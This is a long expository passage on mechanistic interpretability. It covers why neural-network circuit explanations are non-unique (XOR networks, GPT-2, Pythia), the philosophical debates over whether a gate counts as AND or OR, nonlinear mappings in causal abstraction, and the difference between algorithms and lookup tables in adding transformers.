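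Circuits can have near-duplicates too. Suppose we add a third neuron to the two-neuron XOR network, with connections from a and b and an output weight of 0.01. There are now four perfect circuits: one without the new neuron, and three that include it with a connection from a, from b or from both. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove these extras, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one in their networks. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected just because it needs one more neuron.

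The appendix tests many more formulas as well. Méloux and colleagues found 56 ways to write XOR with up to three levels of gates, ignoring the order of inputs, and four of them had perfect mappings in the second network:

1. (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
2. NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b))
3. NOT ((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) AND (a OR b)
4. NOT (((a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b)) OR NOT (a OR b))

By De Morgan's laws, the second formula is the first with intermediate values flipped, and the fourth is the third rewritten the same way. The third formula only adds another check that at least one input is on. So all four combine an OR with an AND, and the formula that checks each acceptable case separately, (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b), is not among them. The swap test ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas and left variations on one idea. It was less decisive about location, since the four formulas had 12 mappings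 in total.

Other features of the method make some counts too low. The count of 85 circuits is complete, but the 535.8 interpretations leave out any gate spread over several neurons, and the 159 mappings cover only two formulas. In the larger experiments, the search skipped circuits that used 70 percent or more of the network because there were too many to check.

### Wider networks and more tasks

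Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks with two to five neurons in each hidden layer:

| Search | Median count, two neurons per layer | Median count, five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Where-then-what (interpretations) | 38 | 910,000 |
| What-then-where (mappings) | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation.

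Some growth in the number of interpretations is inevitable because the choices for each neuron multiply. If each neuron had two acceptable labels regardless of the others, four neurons would give 16 interpretations and ten would give 1,024, without any new idea about how the network works. The number of algorithms is much smaller. In the basic setup, with three neurons per layer, a network had an average of 2.7 matching algorithms and about ten mappings, compared with 107,000 interpretations.

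Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer on one to six gates at once, with a separate output for each gate. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A network with more to compute probably has fewer spare neurons for each task. That gives some reason to expect less ambiguity in a language model, which learns many tasks, but a language model also has far more spare neurons.

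Adding noise to the inputs during training cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms.

The largest network in the study distinguished images of the digits 0 and 1. Méloux and colleagues searched only its final part, which takes three input values and has two hidden layers of three neurons, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier part contains a valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, though many of these are probably near-duplicates.

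### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Researchers can search a language model for a second circuit that avoids the first, although nobody can list every circuit in the model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. (This is a different team from the one that labeled AND and OR gates in the same model.) Their program tries to find a small set of connections that gives correct answers, and whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. It sets all other connections to zero, so each circuit has to work alone. The team calls such a circuit a sheaf. The second search also penalizes the use of any connection from the first circuit.

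On the task with the two names, the search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. Both always scored the correct name higher than the repeated one. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of the same sizes would share only about 46, or 1.9 percent. On other tasks, involving grammar and completing Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent and were 91 to 100 percent accurate.

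Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backups that take over after damage. But their results don't fit two independent mechanisms joined by an OR. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 percent, about the same as guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second circuit works only when much of the rest of the model is switched off.

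The team then ran the search 20 times on the same task. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and the team takes this as evidence against a common core. But each circuit contained about 3 percent of the connections, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 shared connections were also more than 90 percent accurate when run alone. These results look more like a small common core plus parts that vary.

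From the 11, the team extracted a chain of three connections that was 86.7 percent accurate alone. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, on to one late attention head, and from there to the output. They argue that even this chain has no essential part:

- Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher.
- Removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent.
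- When the search could not use any of the three, it found no circuit above 80 percent on the whole task. It did find good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately.

The first two results resemble a gate that needs at least two of its three inputs. A simple chain would fail as soon as one connection was cut, so these connections are presumably also part of other routes. The network can do without any one of the three, but together they seem to matter for any circuit that handles both patterns.

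Overlap also depended on how much of the model's behavior a circuit had to reproduce. With EdgePruning, the least similar pair of circuits for the two-name task overlapped by 34 percent when circuits had to match the model's predictions for every possible next word. When they only had to favor the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4 percent. With ACDC, the team varied only the order in which the search considered attention heads. All the resulting circuits shared 174 connections, about half of the average circuit's 353.

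Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why such pairs should exist. They assume each connection adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. They then divide the possible sums into small cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell and have nearly the same effect. With enough circuits in a cell, some pair must also have little overlap. If the model's top answer outscores the others by a wide enough margin, the small difference between the two circuits' effects won't change the answer.

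The resulting theorem assumes that effects add up linearly and that the model has no normalization layers, which rescale activations. It has to assume separately that the circuits agree with the full model, because two circuits in the same cell agree with each other but may both disagree with the full model.

The counting step is also hard to satisfy. The proof uses a simplified graph with one removable connection for each attention head and MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 156 of these connections, so it has at most 2^156 circuits. If we record n output scores, the proof has to allow for at least 2^n cells. With 156 or more scores, such as one from each of 156 prompts, counting alone can't guarantee a match. The theorem shows how nearly separate circuits could arise, but the experiments are the main evidence that GPT-2 has them.

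### Different circuits, one mechanism

Differences between circuits don't always reflect different computations. Makou and colleagues tested this with circuits they had extracted from Pythia models for copying repeated sequences of common or rare words. Pairs of circuits overlapped by 37 to 79 percent on average, depending on the model. Pairs extracted from words of similar frequency overlapped by only one to three percentage points more than other pairs.

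They then took the connections that appeared in circuits for only one frequency group and added them to the connections shared by all groups. This improved accuracy on the other groups 81 to 97 percent as much as on the group the connections came from. Only 1 to 2 percent of these connections appeared in all three runs of the search, so most of the apparent specialization was probably noise from the search. Swapping internal activations between frequency groups also gave no reliable sign that the groups used different computations.

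A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it can detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue in the prompt determines whether to copy from the prompt or answer from memory. In six of these models, they removed components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts. Their circuit tests then detected the difference. The tests could still miss very small effects, differences between word positions, or differences between features inside one component.

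Some of the apparent conflict with the GPT-2 results comes from whether circuits are compared by their components or by their connections. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each component it includes. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hide differences in connections. The paired circuits in GPT-2 also shared far more components than connections.

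*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) is a small pilot study of single neurons. The models answered questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases, the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

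Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For some questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. Among questions where the full group changed the answer, this happened in 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure, as measured by the gap between its scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a gap below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

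Simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 4, any five neurons change the answer, and two separate subsets of five fit within the 12. If it starts at 6, changing the answer takes seven neurons, so any two subsets that work must share at least two. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly added up, with some shortfall. The separate subsets may therefore be parts of one total, and we needn't treat them as rival mechanisms.

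The three studies measured different kinds of overlap:

| Study | Models | Task | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2 | names, grammar, Python documentation | 4–11% of connections, with a penalty on overlap |
| Makou and colleagues | five Pythia models | copying sequences | 37–79% of connections, with no penalty |
| Yavuz | Qwen3, Llama and Gemma, 1–1.7 billion parameters | two-step questions | no shared neurons between some subsets that work |

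They agree that the circuit found by one search isn't the only one that can do the task, but they differ on whether the alternatives are separate mechanisms. The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger in the Pythia models, where Makou and colleagues tested for one directly.

### When are two explanations the same?

Deciding whether two circuits share a mechanism requires a definition of sameness. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition applies at a chosen level of detail, because they found that definitions that ignored it were unworkable.

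Under this definition, the first two of the four XOR formulas are equivalent. Any network that implements one also implements the other once we swap 0 and 1 in the labels of the intermediate values.

The OR account of the two-neuron XOR network is a coarser version of the counting account, and both can be right about the original network. Any network that implements the counting account also fits the OR account if we round the count and cut the output at 0.5. The reverse isn't true, because a network rebuilt with a true OR gate in place of h1 implements the OR account but doesn't count.

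The formula (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b) is a real alternative to the OR account. The network with g1 and g2 implements this formula but can't implement the OR account, because its hidden layer has the same values on (0,0) and (1,1), where a OR b differs.

Researchers can't examine every network that implements an explanation, so Sun and Toneva use variants that differ only outside each network's circuit. These variants depend on which circuit the researcher starts from, because if a task has two nearly separate circuits, a connection outside one may belong to the other.

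### Does it matter if there are several?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that having several explanations is harmless as long as each lets people predict and control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

This reply works when the explanations agree on everything people will use them for. The OR and counting accounts of the two-neuron XOR network are interchangeable for someone who needs only the cut output, but not if a later layer uses the output as a number. Explanations that place an algorithm in different neurons can also predict different effects from removing one of those neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's purpose in advance, and doing so would show which disagreements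 matter.

Those who want a single explanation can impose stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving closer to the full theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. They also point to proposals for checking each explanation against several criteria.

Combining just two criteria rules out one of the near-duplicate readings of the two-neuron XOR network. Reading the output as "h1 XOR h2" matches every value in ordinary runs but fails in one of the 16 swaps, where h1 is off and h2 is on. The network then outputs −2, which counts as 0, while XOR predicts 1. That reading's IIA is therefore 15/16, while "h1 AND NOT h2" still scores 1. The EdgePruning results in GPT-2 also suggest that stricter requirements help, since the circuits became more alike when they had to reproduce more of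 the model's behavior.

More tests help only if they can expose different mistakes. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to help it name capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the margin by 27 percent, doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect, and the result carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The neurons showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city, which the first three checks had not revealed.

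No test could remove all the ambiguity. If two neurons always have the same activation and the same effect on everything after them, no experiment on the network's behavior can show that only one of them holds a given variable of the algorithm, and the better explanation is that both do.

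## Does a gate's name depend on how its signals are labelled?

The previous sections named all their gates by treating a positive activation as 1 and zero as 0. Under the opposite convention, the same device gets a different name. Philosophers disagree about whether anything makes one name correct. Their arguments also apply to neural networks, where researchers choose which activations stand for 0 and which for 1.

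### One device, two names

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. A low signal is 0.2 to 0.7 volts, and a high signal is 1.0 to 1.5 volts. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
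| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

A gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND if high means 1 and, by De Morgan's laws, an OR if high means 0. The voltages are the same in both cases, so measuring them more carefully can't show which gate it is.

Swapping the labels also turns XOR into its negation, XNOR. Suppose a device's output is high when exactly one of its two inputs is high, so that it computes XOR when high means 1. If high means 0 instead, the output is 0 when the inputs differ and 1 when they match, which is XNOR. In the two-neuron XOR network, swapping every label turns (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) into (a AND b) OR NOT (a OR b), which is also XNOR.

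Some functions stay the same when the labels are swapped. NOT is one, because flipping both its input and its output gives NOT again. Parity with three inputs is another, because flipping the three inputs and the output reverses the answer four times, and the reversals cancel. Such functions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Based on a count by Fresco and colleagues, they make up one in four Boolean functions of two inputs, one in 16 with three inputs, and one in 65,536 with five.

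Swapping labels cannot turn an AND into an XOR, even if we choose the labels separately for each input and output. Relabelling an AND always gives a function with one or three 1s in its truth table, and XOR has two.

### Moving the cut

Labels can also differ in where they divide low from high. Shagrir (2001), in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, imagines a pair of gates whose signals range from 0 to 10 volts:

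- The first outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5.
- The second outputs more than 5 volts if exactly one input is above 5.
- Each outputs less than 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts in all remaining cases.

The gates are an AND and an XOR if everything above 5 volts counts as 1, but both are ORs if the threshold is 2.5 volts. Moving the threshold can therefore change an XOR into an OR, which swapping labels cannot do.

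Neuron h1 in the two-neuron XOR network is ambiguous in the same way, since it looks like an OR or an AND depending on the cut. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have conflated two problems, one of which concerns how physical states are grouped.

### Meaning, structure or surroundings?

According to Dewhurst's *Individuation Without Representation* (2016), the philosopher Mark Sprevak argued in 2010 that a gate's signals must represent something before the gate can count as an AND or an OR. The representation can be as simple as 5 volts standing for 1 or for 0.

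Shagrir also appeals to what the signals represent, but he starts from the device's task. A brain or a machine may have several logical structures, depending on where we divide its physical signals into values. When scientists explain how it does a task, they use only the structure that underlies that task. If they counted every structure, tiny physical differences between two people's visual systems could make their computations different, and no theory of vision would cover both. Shagrir concludes that what the signals represent helps determine which structure is relevant.

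He gives the example of a neuron that fires at 0 to 5 millivolts for green objects and at 5 to 10 for red ones, which puts the dividing line at 5 millivolts. The line would be in the same place if the two ranges stood for round and rectangular objects, because only the grouping matters. But the grouping doesn't determine whether red is 1 or 0, so it doesn't determine whether the gate is AND or OR.

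A more structured task can settle that choice. With the cut at 5 volts, Shagrir's AND and XOR gates together add two binary digits. The AND gate gives the left digit of the answer and the XOR gate gives the right. If low voltages meant 1 instead, the device would give 0 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 3, so someone who knows that it adds can work out which voltage means 1.

Dewhurst argues that physical structure is enough to identify a computation. Suppose one gate's output is high only when both inputs are high, and another's is low only when both inputs are low. We can tell these gates apart without knowing which voltage means 1. He accepts that their physical structure doesn't determine which is an AND and which is an OR, and concludes that a device's logic is not an intrinsic part of its computation.

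This makes computations very specific to their hardware. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different functions. Dewhurst acknowledges that his view, taken to an extreme, might imply that no two physical systems perform the same computation. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter.

Fresco and colleagues accept that the device computes both functions and don't regard this as a problem. They propose that the structures around it can "tap off" one of the functions. Their main example is a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects. One part of the neuron adds a signal for the object's size to a signal for its speed. Earlier parts compress the signals roughly logarithmically, and a later part reverses the compression. Since adding logarithms is a way of multiplying, the neuron as a whole multiplies.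 With different structures around it, the part that adds could serve for plain addition.

Which logic gate a system counts as can also depend on its surroundings. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan discusses Shagrir's example of a system that connects two sensors to an arm. We would call the system an OR gate if stimulating either sensor moves the arm, and an AND gate if the arm moves only when both are stimulated.

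The surroundings may have ambiguous labels too, which leads to a regress. Fresco and colleagues reply that the regress can stop at something that isn't itself computing, such as a moving arm. Otherwise, a researcher may only be able to say that a part computes AND under a particular description of its neighbors.

None of these philosophers claims that the voltages alone make the device an AND gate. They disagree about whether being an AND gate is part of what the device computes, and about what besides the voltages could make it one. A researcher describing a neural network usually only needs to state which activations count as 1.

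### Can a wall compute XOR?

A more radical argument allows any mapping between physical states and computational states. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* attributes to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) the claim that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. Searle said, for example, that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the wall's moving molecules matches the program's structure.

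A simple version of the trick works for XOR. Suppose we observe a wall at four moments, with its molecules arranged differently each time. We pair the moments with the four rows of XOR's truth table, then declare that the second and third arrangements mean 1 and the others mean 0. The wall now "outputs" XOR. If we declare instead that only the fourth arrangement means 1, it "outputs" AND, so the gate depends entirely on the mapping we chose.

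In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) argued that Putnam's argument fails and developed a stricter account of implementation. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. On his account, a system implements a computation only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs and has separate parts for the separate parts of the computation.

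The wall meets neither requirement. If we had paired the second moment with the input (1,1), the wall would still have been in the arrangement we had declared to mean 1, but XOR of (1,1) is 0. The wall also has no separate parts for a, b and the steps between them. The two-neuron XOR network meets both requirements, because changing an input changes the hidden neurons as the counting account predicts, and each hidden neuron is a separate part.

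Mark Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* disputes the appeal to counterfactuals. In neural networks, however, researchers can easily test counterfactual behavior by running other inputs and patching activations.

Correct counterfactual behavior does not by itself show that a system computes a gate. For example, a panel with two switches can store a and b without combining them. If we label the settings (0,1) and (1,0) "XOR is 1" and the other two "XOR is 0", the label is correct however the switches are set. But the labelling computes the XOR, and no separate part of the panel holds the result.

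Chalmers's requirements don't settle whether the voltage gate is an AND gate or an OR gate, because the gate responds correctly to every input under either labelling and its inputs and output are separate parts. Shagrir similarly says that his own argument relies only on the modest claim that some systems implement more than one structure.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

A neural network can resemble the panel of switches, because its activations may preserve enough information for a powerful mapping to do the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when researchers allow any reversible mapping of a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by contrast, uses only rotations or similar linear maps. They proved that, under five assumptions, some mapping makes any algorithm for a task fit any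 network that performs it:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
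5. The network gives the correct answers.

The fit covers swaps of values that the algorithm and the network can take on real inputs, which are the swaps that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures.

A more flexible mapping can improve the score of the OR account of the two-neuron XOR network. When y is read as a number, mapping the OR to h1 and the AND to h2 gives an IIA of only 10/16.

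A linear mapping does better. The difference h1 − h2 equals a OR b on all four inputs, and h2 equals a AND b, so the output is y = OR − AND. The only mistake occurs when a swap leaves OR off and AND on, a combination that never occurs in ordinary runs. The network then outputs −1 where the algorithm gives 0, so IIA is 15/16 for each variable.

A nonlinear mapping can remove that mistake. It keeps the linear mapping's labels for the three pairs of hidden activations that occur in ordinary runs, but sends "OR off, AND on" to the pair h1 = 4 and h2 = 2. No binary input produces this pair, but it gives the right output, since 4 − 2·2 = 0. IIA is now 1. We chose the pair because it gives the output we wanted, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

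The theorem doesn't apply to this network, because its hidden layer doesn't preserve which input was on. Even a nonlinear mapping can't recover that information, and this limits which algorithms can fit. Large networks may limit them less. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, ignoring rounding errors, and they cite evidence that trained models come close.

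They then tested whether gradient descent can find such mappings. Their nonlinear mappings were small neural networks in which every step could be reversed. They used a three-layer network to decide whether (w = x) = (y = z). With linear mappings, IIA for the two equality variables dropped sharply in the third layer. With a nonlinear mapping, it was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the mapping. Even when the network had random weights and couldn't do the task, the most complex mapping reached an IIA above 80 percent.

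They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the two-name task. The proposed algorithm first determines whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then chooses the answer. Nonlinear mappings gave an IIA of 100 percent in randomly initialized models of every size. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

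In the largest model, an eight-layer mapping gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Simpler mappings reached perfect IIA later. Linear mappings came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

This pattern suggests that linear mappings reveal more about what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task.

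The mappings worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. A mapping that captured a general "ABAB or ABBA" variable should also have worked for the new names, so testing on unfamiliar inputs is a useful check. Geiger and colleagues used another check as a control, fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network.

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting mappings to linear ones when there is reason to believe that the model represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so. A stricter rule, similar to Chalmers's requirement of separate parts, would require a separate group of neurons for each variable. But that rule would reject the correct account of the small AND network that stores its two inputs in a rotated form.

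None of these restrictions prevents swapping 0 and 1. The swap replaces x with 1 − x, which is about as simple as a mapping can be. Limiting the complexity of mappings can rule out far-fetched algorithms, but it can't determine whether a gate is AND or OR.

### Does a ReLU's zero mean "off"?

A ReLU neuron seems to offer a physical reason to prefer one labelling. An output of 0 adds nothing to any later neuron's sum, whatever the weights, while a positive output changes the sum wherever the weight isn't zero. The low voltage in the electronic gate has no such role.

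The ReLU also limits which gates a single neuron can compute. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is an exact AND, but no choice of weights and bias gives an exact OR. An OR neuron would have to output 1 on (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Going from (0,1) to (1,1) changes only a, so a's weight would have to be 0, and by the same reasoning so would b's. The neuron would then also output 1 on (0,0). The same argument rules out every gate that outputs 1 on exactly three of the four input pairs.

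Changing a threshold unit's threshold can switch it from AND to OR, but an exact ReLU gate that depends on both inputs is always positive for just one row of its truth table. This is a good reason to call such a neuron "on" when its output is positive, because the neuron is then a detector for one combination of inputs, a description that fits the weights directly.

But it doesn't make the opposite label wrong. If a neuron's output h has weight w into a later neuron with bias c, then

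w·h + c = (c + w) − w·(1 − h)

We can write the input to the later neuron in two ways: w·h + b = −w·(1 − h) + (b + w). On the left, h = 1 contributes w. On the right, we relabel the signal as 1 − h, so h = 0 counts as 1 and contributes −w, and adding w to the bias makes up the difference. The two sides are always equal, so we can't choose between the descriptions by measuring the later neuron. In the XOR network, y = h1 − 2·h2 is the same as y = h1 + 2·(1 − h2) − 2. We can say that h2 subtracts 2 when both inputs are on, or that "not both" adds 2 to an output with a bias of −2.

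A bias can also make a later neuron turn on when an earlier one is off. A neuron that computes ReLU(h2) is on when both inputs are on, while one that computes ReLU(1 − h2) is on in every other case. A network could contain both, using h2 as AND in one part and as NAND in another. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku work somewhat like the second neuron, since they stay on when the features for familiar names are off.

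Zero is harder to reinterpret in a network without biases or any other signal that is always on. A ReLU network with no biases always outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, because every sum in the network is 0. It can compute XOR, as the network with g1 and g2 does, but not XNOR, which must output 1 on (0,0). A person can still relabel its inputs and outputs from outside.

Relabeling a neuron leaves the network unchanged, but replacing it with its mirror image, which outputs 1 − s instead of s, requires new weights. With the S-shaped neurons that Rumelhart and colleagues used, reversing the signs of a neuron's weights and bias produces this mirror image. Adjusting the later weights and biases then keeps the network's output exactly the same.

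A ReLU has no such exact mirror. Reversing the signs in h2 gives m = ReLU(1 − a − b), which is NOT (a OR b) on binary inputs, whereas 1 − h2 is NOT (a AND b). Changing a bias can't turn one into the other. Replacing h2 with m also requires the sum a + b, which h1 happens to supply:

y = 2 − h1 − 2·m

This network outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs, so it computes XOR, but its hidden neuron detects "both off" instead of "both on". Recording the hidden activations would show a difference from the original network that relabelling alone could not produce.

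In a language model, the text gives the input and output labels an ordinary meaning. A prompt either mentions Dallas or doesn't, and the model either answers "Austin" or gives another answer. We still choose how to label the signals in between. If a gate activates "say Austin" only when the features for "Texas" and "say a capital" are both on, it is an AND for those features. If we instead track the absence of all three features, the same gate is an OR, because "say Austin" is absent when either of the other two is absent.

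## When do gates amount to an algorithm rather than a stored table?

Researchers can name each gate once they agree on which activations count as 1, but a network made entirely of named gates might still only look up stored answers. Most of these studies belong to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". Whether a lookup would meet this definition depends on what counts as an algorithm.

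### Knuth's conditions and Marr's levels

The computer scientist Donald Knuth listed five conditions for an algorithm in *The Art of Computer Programming* (1968):

- Finiteness: it stops after a finite number of steps.
- Definiteness: every step is precise and unambiguous.
- Input: it takes zero or more values from outside.
- Output: it produces at least one result.
- Effectiveness: every step is basic enough for a person to carry out exactly with pencil and paper.

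A single AND gate meets all five of Knuth's conditions for an algorithm. So does the instruction "find the row that matches the inputs and copy the answer". The conditions exclude vague instructions and procedures that never stop, but not lookup tables. Knuth also described an algorithm as a set of rules for solving a type of problem. That suggests something more general than a list of answers, though a type of problem could be as small as XOR, which has only four possible inputs.

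The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation in *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The register's function is addition, which is the right operation for combining prices. Its procedure includes how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, which might be to add the lowest digits first and carry. Its hardware is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same procedure with very different parts.

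Looking up a sum in a table and working it out by carrying digits compute the same function by different procedures. A gate can be a step in a procedure or a part of the hardware that carries it out. The formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) describes a procedure for computing XOR, but "this neuron is an AND gate" may describe only a part, just as "this transistor is a switch" does.

### One circuit or one procedure

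AND, OR and NOT gates can compute any finite truth table, so finding that a network consists of gates doesn't rule out a stored table. The number of gates is more informative. There are 2^(2^n) truth tables with n inputs, far more than there are small circuits. Claude Shannon used this fact in 1949 to show that almost every table needs at least about 2^n/n gates, which is about 52,000 for 20 inputs. Adding two ten-bit numbers also takes 20 inputs, but 50 gates are enough. A circuit that is so much smaller than its table must use some regularity in the task.

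A circuit also has a fixed number of inputs, so one that adds ten-bit numbers has no place for an eleventh bit. Complexity theorists therefore study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length. If the circuits in a family can be unrelated, the family can do things that no algorithm can. Suppose we number all computer programs and let the circuit for inputs of length n always output 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit is trivial, but no algorithm can find the right circuit for every length, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

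A uniform family excludes such cases by requiring a single program that can write out the circuit for any input length, so one procedure covers all lengths.

An ordinary layered network with a fixed number of inputs corresponds to one circuit. A recurrent network applies the same weights to each item in a sequence, so it can act as a loop. Minsky showed that recurrent networks of McCulloch and Pitts's neurons can simulate any finite-state machine, as *A Finite State Machine Approach to Algorithmic Lateral Inhibition* recounts. A transformer also applies the same weights at every token, but it has a fixed number of layers, so it can't run an extra step for each extra digit in its input unless it writes intermediate results into its output.

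### Four ways to add

Binary addition works column by column. In each column, a full adder takes one digit from each number, a and b, and the carry from the column to the right, c:

- sum = a XOR b XOR c
- carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

A column produces a carry if both digits are 1, or if exactly one is 1 and a carry comes in. Both formulas use a XOR b, so a full adder needs only five gates. Adding 3 (011) and 1 (001) goes like this:

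| Column | a | b | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| twos | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| fours | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sums, read from the bottom up, give 100, which is 4.

The two-neuron XOR network already does this for a column with no incoming carry, since its output y is the sum and h2 is the carry. Adding one more neuron makes it a full adder, which also handles an incoming carry c. With t = a + b + c, the outgoing carry is ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2), and the sum is t minus twice that carry.

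An adding device could consist of one full adder, a fixed chain of them, a rule that reuses one adder for every column, or a table of answers:

| Device | What it contains | Numbers longer than n bits | Effect of one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full adder | 5 gates | adds only one column | errors in that column |
| Chain of n adders | 5n gates | no adders for the extra columns | errors in one column, and in higher ones if the carry is wrong |
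| Repeated rule | 5 gates, one stored carry and a loop | adds them | errors in every column where the faulty case arises |
| Table | 2^(2n) answers | no matching rows | one wrong answer |

The chain, the repeated rule and a complete table give identical answers on n-bit numbers. Testing the network on questions left out of training can reveal a table that contains only the training examples. If the network can accept longer numbers, testing it on them distinguishes the repeated rule from the chain. Damaging one component inside the network shows whether several columns rely on it.

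Another test is to change the carry, which a stored table doesn't have. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) sets out such an experiment for language models. The base prompt is 347 + 231 = 578, and the source prompt is 347 + 415 = 762, which carries from the units to the tens. Researchers patch the neurons that handle the units digit with their activations from the source prompt. The answer should become 582 if these neurons also pass on the carry, or 572 if another part of the model handles it.

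### A transformer with a short carry

The smallest trained transformers fall between these devices. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit decimal numbers. Training covered only 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so the model's low error can't come from memorized answers.

The model writes its answer from left to right, so it can't use the school method of starting with the units. Quirke and Barez describe how it finds the thousands digit:

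1. One head adds the two thousands digits and keeps the last digit of the result.
2. Another head checks whether the hundreds digits add up to at least 10, or to exactly 9.
3. The remaining head checks whether the tens digits add up to at least 10.
4. The MLP layer adds 1 if the hundreds reach 10, or if they make exactly 9 and the tens reach 10.

This has the same structure as the carry formula for a full adder. In decimal, two digits that sum to 9 pass on an incoming carry, just as two bits do in binary when a XOR b is 1.

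Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average. On questions without carries, replacing the output of the head that adds the digits raised the model's loss, the error measure that training reduces, from 0.05 to 3.7. Replacing the output of either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

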